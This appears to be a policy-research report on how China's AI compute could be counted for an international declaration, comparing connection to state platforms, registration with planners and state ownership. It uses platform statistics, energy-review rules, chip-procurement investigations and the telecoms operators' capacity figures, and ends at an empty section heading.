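The best-known figures for the national network count monitored compute. Deng told Wang and Wu that the monitoring system covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, and in August 2026 第一财经 reported 1.45 million PFLOPS "within the scope of monitoring". Xinhua's figure of about 70 per cent of intelligent compute "connected" to the platform also refers to monitored capacity. None of these reports gives the share of this capacity that is for sale through the platform, or the share that has ever run a job the platform sent.

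Scheduling on a national scale is still mostly a plan. 林 lists putting integrated scheduling into practice among the China Computing Power Platform's next steps. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told 人民日报客户端 that it was still unsettled in practice how to schedule compute, whether one body should do it and how to divide the proceeds. These are fairly basic questions, and the system already reports most of the country's AI capacity as connected. Cao Zhennan of the national research centre for high-performance computer engineering told 中国证券报 in 2025 that getting different chips and servers to work together is difficult, but that the commercial side may be harder because each centre has its own operator, owner and business model.

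Some of the capacity counted as monitored may have only the weakest kind of connection. When Ningxia's platform joined the monitoring platform, 中国新闻网's *宁夏算力监测调度平台接入全国一体化算力网* (2026) reported that the region's computing resources had connected to the national network. The article thus treated one link between two platforms as connecting the whole region. If some data centres in Ningxia send the regional platform only a total every few months, the link to Shenzhen does not make that total more up to date.

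Reported capacity must also include capacity that officials do not monitor live, because they could not state the monitored share without an estimate of the national total.

The interconnection system's figure is much smaller. 中国信通院 reports that by December 2025, 136 of the more than 7,000 organisations that provide compute in China had connected to the national node, with a combined 117 EFLOPS. The industry ministry's five-year plan for the sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), puts China's intelligent compute at 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025. Even if all 117 EFLOPS came from AI chips and were measured at the same precision as the ministry's figure, they would be only about 7 per cent of that total. A few months later, the monitoring platform's figure was more than ten times the 117 EFLOPS. A declaration of "connected capacity" could therefore have given either figure and been accurate.

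### How a supplier joins the interconnection system

The interconnection system has the clearest joining procedure, which the construction plan sets out step by step. Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to rent out 2,000 AI chips.

A compute provider first registers with the regional node's service centre, which checks the provider's identity. The node's identifier system then issues a compute identifier, a unique code for the resource. The ministry's 2025 interconnection plan bases this code on the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) describes addresses that can narrow from a city to a server to an individual chip.

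Next, the company files the resource with the national node, and the regional node adds it to its library of identifiers. This filing is separate from the project filing in the registration test. In the construction plan's terms, the resource has now "entered the network and the market" (入网入市).

The plan describes the technical link only after that. The node's software connects to the supplier's through a standard interface. A customer can then ask the service centre for capacity, and the node searches for chips and network routes that fit the request. Other interfaces collect data on the resource, platform, scheduling and applications, which the node passes up to the national node.

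The connection test depends on which step counts as joining the network, because a supplier can have an identifier and a filing before any data flow between its machines and the node. If membership begins with the filing, the Shanghai company's chips count at once, but if it begins with the interface, they count later, or never if the company drops out before connecting.

A declaration that listed compute identifiers would be easier to audit than one that gave only a total, because each identifier is unique. But under the interconnection plan, an identifier can stand for a virtual machine, a software container or an interface through which customers call a service, rather than a chip. The national node had collected 1.02 million identifiers by December 2025, and nobody could convert that figure into a number of chips without descriptions of what the identifiers stand for.

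The descriptions can also go out of date, as CAICT's own researchers recognise. In *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计* (2026), 刘如明, 张仁磊, 何永翀 and colleagues argue that traditional identifiers do not describe or locate computing resources well enough and do not keep up with changes in real time. They propose a design that continually checks identifiers and authenticates who is behind them.

### What a connected site sends

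The city of Xiamen, on the south-east coast, shows how much data a platform can collect. Its technical manual for data centres, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), lists everything a centre has to send to the city's scheduling platform, most of it once a day.

| Subject | What the centre reports |
|---|---|
| AI chips | The brand, model and performance of every card, and the server that holds it |
| Servers | Processors, memory and storage capacity |
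| Customers | Name, official registration code and industry |
| Daily use | Compute rented by each customer, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Sales | Compute sold, compute left over, and number of customers |
| Hourly use | 24 readings a day for each customer, covering processors, memory, storage and bandwidth |
| Contracts | Dates, value and purpose, with documents attached |

This is far more than a satellite could reveal. The hourly readings also give a rough idea of what the chips are doing, because a large training job tends to keep many chips busy for days or weeks, whereas use by the public often rises and falls with the time of day.

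However, the data have gaps that an arms-control inspector would notice. Centres report performance in trillions of operations per second, but the form has no field for precision, so the city's total could mix 8-bit and 16-bit figures. If the manufacturer gives a range, the centre enters the maximum. The overall "usage rate" is the share of capacity that customers have rented, so a centre that has leased half of its chips reports 50 per cent even if every chip is switched off. Only the hourly readings show actual use. The contract form has 13 codes for the customer's purpose, including transport, health care and agriculture, but none for training an AI model.

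The hourly readings also arrive in a daily report, so Xiamen's monitoring is not quite live. That would hardly matter for an international declaration, which might be due once a year. A more serious problem is that the data centre writes the report itself. Xiamen requires encryption and a digital signature, which keep outsiders from reading or altering the report and show who sent it, but not whether it is true. A centre could leave a hall of servers out of its inventory and still sign and encrypt the report.

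The form seems designed for centres that rent out their compute. Compute is either "sold" or "left over", and neither category fits a company that uses its own chips for its own models. Every message must also give the type of resource pool, and the only permitted value is "public". In Xiamen this may just mean a public cloud, which serves many customers, but it matches the limit that the industry ministry places on the whole interconnection system.

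### Who has to join

The ministry's interconnection plan is limited throughout to "public" compute, and aims to connect the country's leading computing companies first, by 2026. Neither the plan nor the explanation from the ministry bureau responsible for it, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), defines the term.

"Public" compute here most naturally means capacity offered to outside customers, whoever owns it. It almost certainly does not mean state-owned compute, since the plan refers to the public compute *of* leading companies. A company can evidently own both public and non-public compute. The bureau says the purpose is to let users look up and call on capacity that belongs to different owners.

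On this reading, one building can contain both public and non-public compute. Volcano Engine sells computing to customers, while its parent, ByteDance, also trains its own models. If the Datong centre does both, only some of its chips are public compute, and the company could change that share overnight by reassigning chips, without altering the hardware.

Even for public compute, joining appears to be voluntary. In a June 2026 notice, Shanghai invites companies to apply as "ecosystem partners". A supplier must promise to connect to the platforms, report the type and amount of its compute and provide a stable service. In return, the city offers introductions to customers, promotion and, for some partners, money or favourable policies. The notice contains no penalty for companies that do not apply.

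This could change. The ministry's five-year plan calls for automated monitoring and for new rules on interconnection, service quality and responsibility for safe operation. Those rules could include a duty to report, and the government has many ways to pressure a reluctant company. But the plan lists the rules as work to be done by 2030 and does not say that joining will become compulsory.

When joining is voluntary, some sites are left out by accident and others because their operators have good reasons to stay out. A small data centre may not find the paperwork worthwhile. An AI company with no spare capacity would gain nothing from filling in a form like Xiamen's, and would reveal the size of its chip clusters and how heavily it uses them. Companies with foreign chips they would rather not disclose have a further reason to stay out, since Xiamen asks for the brand and model of every card.

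The largest omission is therefore likely to be the internal chip clusters of private AI companies, though its size is hard to estimate. The monitoring platform is not restricted to public compute, and it covers so much more than the interconnection system that it probably includes some internal clusters. For example, a private campus in Horinger might be included through Horinger's own monitoring platform. But officials have not published a list of monitored sites or a breakdown by owner, so the roughly one-third of intelligent compute still outside the platform in August could be mostly private AI clusters, mostly small server rooms, or something else.

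### Monitored but never used

Suppose the private company with 20,000 chips outside the hubs lets the provincial platform read its load every hour but refuses all outside jobs. Official sources differ on whether this would make it part of the national network.

A 20 EFLOPS facility that a state platform monitors but no platform can schedule would probably not count as part of the network under the National Data Administration's definition. The network exists to promote unified scheduling, and the facility's chips would not serve that purpose. The official statistics suggest that the facility does count, since its capacity would enter the monitored total.

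The network is partly comparable to an electricity grid. A power station that is on standby all winter but never used is still part of the grid, because the grid operator could call on it. A factory generator that has a meter but cannot export power is different, because the operator can see it but cannot use it. Similarly, a data centre with spare chips and a working interface belongs to the network even if no customer ever uses it. The private company's site resembles the factory generator, because it is visible to the network but cannot supply it with computing power.

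This distinction is probably the better one for describing how the network works, but it would be a poor one for a declaration, because it would leave out the chips that an AI company closes to outside jobs and uses for its own models.

### Unplugging a site

If the company later cut the link, its 20,000 chips would keep running in the same building on the same power supply, but the monitored total would fall by 20 EFLOPS. Under a strict connection test, the site would no longer count as part of the national network.

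Chinese planners expect some suppliers to leave. The interconnection plan calls for common rules on how resources exit the system as well as how they join, and Shanghai asks its partners to stay for only a year, in principle. A broken fibre or a software fault can also interrupt a link for a few hours, but it would be odd to count that as the data centre leaving the network and rejoining it.

Membership could instead depend on the register of compute identifiers. 中国信通院 distinguishes between all identifiers and those for resources currently available, which suggests that a record can survive while the resource is offline. If so, a short fault would not affect membership. But a supplier could still formally withdraw the week before a declaration was due and return the week after. The parties to an agreement could prevent this by counting every site connected at any time in the previous year,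 and the platform's stored data would show which sites those were.

Neither fix would apply to a company that had never connected. It would have no identifier to cancel and no link to cut, and the platform would have no record of its chips.

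## Registration with planners

A company that builds a data centre needs land, electricity and permission to start work, so it leaves records even if it never connects to a state platform. Under the registration test, the site is part of the national network if the investor has filed the project with the development and reform authorities. The private company with 20,000 chips outside the hubs passes this test without revealing how it uses the chips.

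Registration with planners comes from law and planning practice, whereas joining a platform is mostly voluntary. A company that doesn't file the paperwork for a large building project may have to stop work. Planners also keep records far beyond the hubs, because under the 2021 hub plan the other provinces plan their own data centres.

### What each authority records

| Record | Authority | Trigger | Main contents | Public? |
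|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project filing | Development and reform authorities | A company plans a fixed-asset investment that does not need formal approval | Investor, location, scale, content, total investment | Partly |
| Energy review | Mostly development and reform authorities | Expected energy use above a threshold | Energy use, efficiency, carbon emissions | Some decisions and inspection lists |
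| Land and building permits | Natural resources and construction authorities | New land or building work | Plot, floor area, structure | Partly |
| Grid connection | Grid company | A new or larger power supply | Power demand, voltage | Rarely |
| Telecoms licence | Industry ministry or its provincial counterparts | Selling data-centre services to others | Company and permitted services | Names of licence holders |
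| Energy-user supervision | Energy-saving authorities | 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, or 5,000 for some users | Energy use of each legal entity | Assessment results |
| National data survey | National Data Administration | Type of organisation, sometimes with a revenue threshold | Computing capacity, for some organisations | Totals only |

Under the State Council's 2016 regulation on company investment projects, a company files a project on a government website before construction begins. It enters its own details and the project's name, location, scale, content and total investment. The filing is complete once the authority has this information, so officials record the project without approving it. The company may describe its chips under "content", but the regulation does not require it to. The website excludes projects that involve state secrets.

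The website gives each project a code that other authorities also use. Officials could therefore match a filing with the energy review and building permits for the same site. But a data centre built in phases may consist of several projects, each with its own code.

Land records and building permits describe the plot and the structure. The grid company knows how much power the customer has requested, which limits how many chips the site can run, as with the substation in Datong. Telecoms licences reveal less, because a company needs one to sell data-centre services but not to train its own models on its own machines.

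### Energy review

The energy-conservation review is the planners' strongest control over data centres. LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025) reports that, under national rules in force since September 2025, a builder may not start a project that has skipped or failed a required review. The builder must report on energy use, efficiency, carbon emissions and ways to reduce them, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary, *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*.

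Inner Mongolia's 2025 rules apply the same requirement in a national hub and forbid companies from operating a finished site that has not passed. The rules cover projects that government investment authorities manage, so they may leave out military computing centres.

Local governments conduct most reviews. Zhejiang's draft rules divide the reviews by annual energy use in tonnes of coal equivalent, which expresses electricity as the amount of coal with the same energy content. The chip numbers below are again based on an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per H100, running all year.

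| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Average power | H100s | Reviewer in Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | 600 to 3,100 | County, in most cases |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 3,100 to 6,200 | City |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 9.3 to 46 MW | 6,200 to 31,000 | City, on the province's behalf |
| Over 50,000 | Over 46 MW | Over 31,000 | Province |

The private company's 20,000 chips would use energy equal to about 32,000 tonnes of coal a year, so a city office would review the project. The NDRC reviews projects that use 500,000 tonnes or more in sectors the central government specifies. For that threshold, officials can also count the fuel that power stations burn to generate the electricity, roughly 0.3 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour. A site would then need about 190 megawatts, or 127,000 H100s, to qualify for NDRC review. Central planners would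 therefore have to gather most of the details from lower offices.

Those details mainly concern electricity and racks, because planners worry about wasted power and empty halls. The 2024 action plan on low-carbon data centres makes renewable energy an important part of the review. It also discourages new large data centres in cities where existing ones have been running for over a year and less than half the racks are in use. The industry ministry's 2023 compute plan had already called for closer scrutiny of new projects in such areas, and neither policy depends on which chips a company installs.

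Only part of a project's file is public. For example, Beijing's development and reform commission published a list of its energy-review inspections from the last quarter of 2025. The list names the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan district and the project's owner, and records that an online check on 2 December found no violations. It has no information on chips, racks or computing capacity.

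Officials also have trouble supervising projects that have passed review, both during and after construction, according to China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system*. The industry ministry has added computing facilities to its 2026 energy inspections and wants local authorities, in principle, to cover all companies in the listed sectors by the end of 2027, 中国电子报 (2026) reported. Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology (上海市经济和信息化委员会) requires computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (enough for about 1,600 H100s) to file energy returns.

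These returns could show whether a finished site uses as much electricity as its owner predicted. But the national rules on large energy users count consumption by legal entity, so a company's five data centres may appear as a single total. A site shared by several subsidiaries could appear as several smaller users, some of them below the threshold.

### Statistical returns

The National Data Administration collects computing figures directly through an annual survey of data resources. The survey's rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), require central state-owned enterprises, certain banks, national laboratories, national key laboratories and data-service companies to report their computing capacity in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. A data-service company is an IT business with revenue of at least 20 million yuan that spends at least 10 per cent of it on developing data technology.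 This definition should include many AI developers.

Companies outside the IT sector qualify as "data users" in the survey if they have revenue above 100 million yuan and their own computing centre, data centre or private cloud. Their form covers digital spending and the volume of data they use for AI training, but not computing capacity. A private carmaker could therefore be included because it owns a computing centre, yet not have to report the centre's size.

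Even where organisations report capacity, the survey cannot produce a reliable figure for AI chips. Respondents add CPUs and GPUs together and do not state the precision. They also report the share of "intelligent computing servers", but central state-owned enterprises calculate it from the number of servers, while banks and data-service companies use the servers' storage space. Neither method measures the AI servers' share of computing capacity. The forms have no list of chips or data centres.

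Replying is a legal duty. The national Statistics Law, as reprinted in a Beijing statistics bureau manual for a different survey, sets fines of up to 500,000 yuan for a company in serious cases. That is small compared with the cost of AI hardware. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, published in December 2025, describes a Hubei computing project with a budget of 307 million yuan for 128 servers, so the largest fine would be about a fifth of the budget for one server.

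The same law bars officials from passing on information that identifies a respondent or using it for anything other than statistics. The Administration can publish totals, but it could not give other states the companies' individual replies unless the law changed. To declare individual sites, China would probably have to collect the information again under a different rule.

The industry ministry's monitoring project comes closer to a national count of compute. In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions and at "key" computing companies by the end of the year, 环球网 reported. The monitoring runs through the China Computing Power Platform. The announcement does not define a key company or mention a duty for every owner of AI chips to report.

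Neither the ministry nor the National Data Administration appears to run a compulsory survey of all AI compute, and none of the planners' records is a complete register of it. The government still publishes national totals. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the trade-promotion body CCPIT, gives the Administration's count of more than 13.73 million racks at the end of 2025, along with the total for intelligent compute. No single filing or return would be enough to produce these figures, so officials must have combined several sources.

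### Planned chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai

Outsiders have learned a good deal from these records, especially about projects that use foreign chips. The best-known case is Bloomberg's July 2025 investigation, *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions*. The reporters examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for data centres in western China, looking for Nvidia chips that companies could not sell to China without a US licence.

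Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Together the projects were to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, with about 70 per cent of the computing power in a single compound in Yiwu county. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reported that the companies named the H100 and H200 in their investment plans. All 39 projects were outside the eight hubs, so they would fail the location test, but planners knew about them before construction began on most of them.

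The documents showed what the companies intended to buy but not how they would obtain the chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had acquired 115,000 of them or could do so. Former US officials estimated that the whole country had about 25,000 restricted chips, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing.

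Some of the plans also had several phases. The energy company Nyocor planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, but only 250 servers with 2,000 chips in its first phase. Counting the whole plan as installed when that phase opened would have overstated capacity by a factor of two and a half.

Later official figures suggest that much of the planned capacity is still missing. If all 115,000 chips were H100s, they would supply about 114,000 PFLOPS (FP16). Xinjiang's target for the end of 2026 is 60,000 PFLOPS, and Qinghai has at most about 24,000. Even if every chip in both regions came from the 2024 plans, about a quarter of the planned capacity would be missing. The shortfall is probably larger, because the regional figures include Chinese chips and older sites. However, officials may have used a different precision or left restricted chips out of their totals.

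Under the NDRC's 2017 filing rules, an investor who has neither started work nor completed any other formalities within two years must explain the delay or withdraw the filing. If the investor ignores a reminder, the authority removes the project's public record. Any of the 39 projects that never got past the filing stage should now be reaching that deadline, but one that obtained a land permit and went no further could remain on the public record.

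Follow-up investigations, including a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, have found similar plans elsewhere. In Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, a June 2025 tender described a 20,000-PFLOPS hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming GPUs and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If each Huawei server held eight chips at about 0.8 PFLOPS (FP16), those servers alone would supply nearly 29,000 PFLOPS, more than the stated total for the whole hub. The servers may hold fewer chips, or the planners may have calculated the total differently. Either way, even a detailed plan can give an unreliable capacity figure.

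Purchase records are better evidence that chips exist, though a tender shows only that someone wants to buy. C4ADS, a Washington research group, worked with the *New York Times* to search over 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and servers containing them. The buyers included large state-affiliated universities and research laboratories. C4ADS (2026) later studied six months of trade and government records, counted only chips that the documents named, and concluded that its total was almost certainly too low. Investment filings tend to overstate the number of chips, because companies announce more than they build.

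### Small sites and new chips

A chip cluster can be too small for the planners to notice. The lowest threshold in Zhejiang's draft corresponds to about 600 H100s, and Shanghai's rack limit to about 1,600. A company could stay below both by placing 500 chips in each of forty existing buildings. Together, the buildings would hold as many chips as the 20,000-chip site, but the slow links between them would make it harder to train one large model across them.

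Planners can also lose track of which chips are inside a large data centre. Many operators rent space to tenants who bring their own servers. The operator files the project and reports its expected power use. Tenants can then move chips in and out without any change to that filing.

Owners can also replace chips. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, supplies about 0.31 PFLOPS (FP16) and draws up to 400 watts, compared with 0.99 PFLOPS and 700 watts for an H100. A hall with 10 megawatts for its chips could run 25,000 A100s, which supply 7.8 EFLOPS. It could instead run about 14,300 H100s, which supply 14.1 EFLOPS, 80 per cent more with the same electricity.

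The energy rules might apply to such a change, because they cover technical upgrades as well as new buildings. Under Shaanxi's rules, a project that consists only of buying equipment starts once the equipment has arrived and installation begins. Xinjiang's 2026 draft likewise treats a project without building work as starting when installation begins. Using an existing building therefore does not in itself exempt an owner from review.

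It is less clear whether replacing servers counts as a project. Zhejiang's draft counts only the additional energy use when an upgrade leaves the location, main process and main equipment unchanged. If officials treat new chips as routine replacements, the hall in this example adds no energy use and needs no new review. If they treat the chips as new main equipment, the hall's full consumption counts and the owner probably has to apply. Even then, the review would be a more reliable record of the hall's electricity use than of its computing capacity.

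### Empty buildings and university basements

Under a literal reading of the registration test, a data centre counts as part of the national network from the day the investor files the project, which may be before construction starts. The planned compound in Yiwu would have counted with about 80,000 chips planned and none installed.

Planners could wait until construction is finished, since the national energy rules require an acceptance check then. This would exclude undeveloped sites and half-built halls, but not finished halls with few servers. The 2024 action plan aimed to fill at least 60 per cent of the country's data-centre racks by the end of 2025, so up to 40 per cent could have been empty even if the target was met. A filed but empty building belongs to the network as a planned facility, but it should not count towards computing capacity.

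Conversely, a few working chips at a university would probably fail the registration test. Reuters found a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertised a laboratory with eight H200s. They need about 12 kilowatts, far below any energy-review threshold, and a university can buy a server without building anything. The eight H200s that the air force's medical university in Xi'an sought in an August 2025 tender would probably fail the test too. That tender was public, even if planners had no record of the project.

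Other parts of the government may still know about such chips. If the professor's laboratory were a national key laboratory, it would have to report its computing capacity to the National Data Administration's survey, so the chips would be in the state's statistics without a project filing. Both universities are also state institutions, so their chips would count under the ownership test.

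## State ownership

Under the ownership test, the only criterion is whether the state or a state-owned company owns the data centre, so even a military computing centre with no project filing and no outside links would count. The test is easy to apply to a university laboratory, because the university usually owns both the room and the chips, and its own staff run and use them. But at a large commercial site, up to four parties can divide these roles, and some of them may be private.

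### Four roles at one site

The building owner has the halls, the power supply and the cooling. The chip owner holds legal title to the servers and the AI chips inside them. The operator keeps the machines running and assigns work to them. The user is the company or person whose work runs on the chips.

Chinese companies already sell these functions separately. According to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a data-centre business supplies rooms, supporting facilities and security, while its customers look after the hardware. It charges for racks, space and bandwidth. A cloud business rents out virtual servers and storage, and charges by specification and time. CAICT's broader category of intelligent computing services covers capacity that customers can buy and schedule, whoever owns the physical facilities, so it is hard to tell from sales figures for these services who owns the chips.

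A private AI company could rent a hall from China Telecom and fill it with 10,000 of its own H100s. It could instead own the building and lease 10,000 chips from China Telecom. Or it could rent the same capacity as a cloud service, with China Telecom supplying and running everything.

| Role | Own chips in a China Telecom hall | Leased chips in its own building | Cloud service from China Telecom |
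|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | State | Private | State |
| Chip owner | Private | State | State |
| Operator | Private | Private | State |
| User | Private | Private | Private |

If "state-owned" refers to the building, the rented hall counts and the company's own building does not. If it refers to the chips, the reverse is true. A test based on the operator would include only the cloud service, and one based on the user would include nothing. In every case, the chips would supply about 9.9 EFLOPS (FP16), and the company could train the same model on them.

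The chip owner is the most natural choice for measuring capacity, since the chips do the computing, but ownership can change as soon as a contract is signed. The company could sell its 10,000 chips to a state-owned leasing firm and rent them back the same day. The training run would continue without interruption, and 9.9 EFLOPS would become state-owned. A sale in the other direction would remove state-owned chips from a declaration just as easily.

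### From central state firms to private ones

CAICT divides the main cloud providers into those backed by state capital (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) and those backed by private capital (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). This works well for the largest providers but leaves no place for companies that the state partly owns, or supports without owning a share.

Even the central state firms have outside shareholders. China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) traces the company's ownership from its Hong Kong listing, through holding companies in the British Virgin Islands, to a second company listed in Shanghai. The ultimate parent is a state-owned enterprise. A rule based on control would count all of China Unicom's chips as state-owned, while a rule based on shareholdings would assign some to private investors. Control makes more sense as the basis, because a minority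 shareholder cannot decide how the chips are used.

Local governments own many smaller centres, often through companies they set up for the purpose. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) finds that use of AI computing centres varies widely, and says those led by local governments and state-capital platforms in particular need to deliver more value. It attributes the problem partly to a habit of putting construction ahead of operation, and advises governments to find out what local industry needs before building. But Ningbo's centre has run at more than 80 per cent of capacity, and a county-level centre at Lichuan in Hubei passed 80 per cent within three months of launching its AI model services.

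Most of these centres are too small to train the largest models. CAICT says the typical local centre has hundreds of PFLOPS, enough to adapt an existing model to a particular industry or run one for customers. Wuhan's centre has 400 PFLOPS, equal to about 400 H100s. Training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 or more chips. A declaration of local-government centres could therefore list many sites but cover very little of the capacity that other states would worry about.

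Mixed ventures are harder to classify. The state-controlled carmaker Changan Automobile and the private company Baidu jointly built a computing centre with 1.42 EFLOPS. CAICT reports that it runs on Baidu's software platform and that Changan uses it to develop self-driving systems. Changan is therefore a user and Baidu is at least partly the operator, but "jointly built" does not establish who owns the chips. In Wenzhou, a city data company runs the local AI computing centre and offers model services with private partners. The city would still own the centre even if a private partner did most of the work.

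Subsidies do not change ownership either. A private company that receives cheap land in a cluster, or money from Shanghai for joining its platforms, still owns its chips. State investment is less clear-cut. China Telecom uses direct investments and funds to build ties with technology companies, including the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX. A small stake would not make such a company state-owned under a control rule, but several small stakes held by different state bodies might, so a scope rule would have to specify whether to add them together.

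### Owned, rented and connected

Officials publish no breakdown of national AI capacity by owner, so an estimate of the state's share has to start with company accounts. Each of the three telecoms operators reports a total for intelligent compute, but the totals measure different things.

| Operator | Capacity, mid-2026 | What the total includes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 118.8 EFLOPS | 70.8 owned, about 48 connected | Not stated |
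| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS | Self-built and rented, without a split | FP16 |
| China Unicom | Over 45 EFLOPS | Not stated | Not stated |

China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describes the 118.8 EFLOPS as "self-owned and accessed". It lists the company's own capacity separately, in a passage on infrastructure. Treating the whole 118.8 EFLOPS as company property would overstate its holdings by about two-thirds. The company's own capacity is growing quickly, by 24.8 EFLOPS in six months.

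China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's total includes both self-built and rented capacity. Renting usually gives the company a right to use the chips for a fixed period. Connecting chips to China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang, may give China Telecom much less than that, since a connection can range from reporting a total to letting the platform fully dispatch the chips. The two companies' headline totals are therefore less comparable than their nearly equal size suggests.

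China Unicom's figure is the least informative. The company reported 45 EFLOPS in its annual report for 2025 and "exceeded 45 EFLOPS" six months later. Its investment in computing rose by more than 80 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026, so it would be surprising if capacity had barely changed. The new machines may not have been running yet, or the company may not have updated the number.

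In July 2026, CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告（2026年）* (2026) put the capacity connected to Xirang at more than 77 EFLOPS, far below the total that China Telecom reported for the end of June. CAICT, too, most likely used an old figure.

Counting owned and connected capacity together makes sense for a company selling computing, because customers want to know how much they can obtain through Xirang and may not care who bought the chips. The practice creates two problems for a count of state-owned capacity.

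A state company's compute total can include privately owned chips. China Telecom describes Xirang as a way for customers to manage their own resources centrally as well as to obtain public compute. The private company in the rented hall might use Xirang to manage its own chips. Its 9.9 EFLOPS could then be counted in China Telecom's total, even though China Telecom had bought none of the chips.

Adding the operators' totals together can also count the same chips more than once. If a private supplier rents 2,000 PFLOPS to China Mobile and also connects the machines to China Telecom's Xirang platform, both operators could include them. The sum would then show 4,000 PFLOPS at state companies, although the state owned none of it. City platforms can add to the overlap. By July 2025 Shanghai's scheduling platform offered more than 18,000 PFLOPS, according to CAICT. Its suppliers included the local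 businesses of all three operators, the city-owned company INESA, and private firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime. Some suppliers were as far away as Karamay in Xinjiang. Adding the platform's total to the operators' would count some state-owned chips twice and include private ones.

The operators' three totals add up to about 277 EFLOPS, or 13 per cent of China's intelligent compute in June 2026, if all the figures use FP16. Excluding the capacity that China Telecom connects but does not own leaves about 229 EFLOPS, or 10 per cent. Only China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS, about 3 per cent, is explicitly the company's own. The operators probably own the chips behind well over 3 per cent of the compute, because China Mobile must have built a good part of its capacity, but on these figures their share cannot be much above 10 per cent.

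National capacity is also growing faster than the operators can easily match. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports the industry ministry's total for the end of September. If that total is comparable with the June figure, China added about 407 EFLOPS in three months, more than the three operators' combined capacity.

### Landlords and chip owners

The operators own a much larger share of China's data centres than of its AI chips. China Unicom has more than 1.15 million standard racks, about 8 per cent of the national count at the end of 2025, but only about 2 per cent of the country's intelligent compute.

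China Telecom's electricity figures show the same gap. The company says its data centres have a power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts. If its own 70.8 EFLOPS came entirely from H100s, they would need about 107 megawatts, or just over 1 per cent of that capacity. Less efficient chips that needed three times the power would still use only about 4 per cent. The rest must be for ordinary servers, customers' equipment and empty racks, but the company does not give the proportions. A test based on who owns the building would therefore include a great deal of private hardware.

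The operators' next projects could widen or narrow the gap. Caixin's *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (2026) reports that China Telecom plans a gigawatt-scale computing campus. One gigawatt could power about 670,000 H100s, which would supply 660 EFLOPS, more than twice what the three operators reported in June. Whether that capacity became state-owned would depend on who installed the equipment. China Telecom and China Mobile have also begun procuring more than 55 billion yuan of AI "supernodes", which link many AI chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. These would add to state-owned compute wherever the operators installed them.

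### What private companies have

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are harder to measure. CAICT describes the building programmes of Alibaba and ByteDance without giving totals. Alibaba's Lingjun system can link up to 100,000 GPUs, but that is its design limit, not a count of installed chips. ByteDance's Volcano Engine builds some centres itself and others with partners, including in Inner Mongolia and Anhui. Under these partnerships, ByteDance may use or operate sites that other companies own.

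If Volcano Engine used a quarter of the Datong substation's maximum capacity to run about 50,000 H100s, that one centre would supply slightly more computing capacity than China Unicom's reported total. This is a rough estimate based on power supply, whereas China Unicom's figure at least describes computing capacity.

Tencent has disclosed more about its spending than about its hardware. Its capital investment in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, below target because it could not buy enough GPUs, according to the financial newspaper 中国证券报 in June 2026. In the first quarter of 2026 it invested 31.9 billion yuan, almost as much as the 32.4 billion yuan China Telecom invested in the whole first half of the year. China Telecom's figure includes mobile masts and fibre as well as data centres. China Unicom put only about 9 billion yuan into computing over the same six months. Tencent's total also covers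 more than AI chips, but a private internet company can clearly outspend a state operator on computing.

Private companies probably own most of the remaining capacity. Subtracting the operators' combined total from the June figure leaves about 1,900 EFLOPS. Supplying that much would take nearly 4,800 centres the size of Wuhan's, so ordinary local-government centres cannot account for it. Other state firms, national laboratories, universities and a few unusually large local projects must own some of it. They would need to own about half to match the private sector, and no published figures suggest that they do. This inference relies on the absence of such figures, which is weaker evidence than a list of owners.

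Internet companies account for 53 per cent of the use of intelligent compute, against 9 per cent for government and 4 per cent for telecoms, according to a market-research estimate cited by CAICT. CAICT also reports that ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day in March 2026. The National Data Administration's count for the whole country was just over 140 trillion. If the two counts used the same method, Doubao would have made up about 85 per cent of the national total.

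ByteDance did not necessarily own 85 per cent of the chips doing this work, since it could have rented some, perhaps from state operators. Tokens also do not measure the computing used for training. The comparison is good evidence of who uses Chinese compute, but much weaker evidence of who owns it.

### Whether ownership matters

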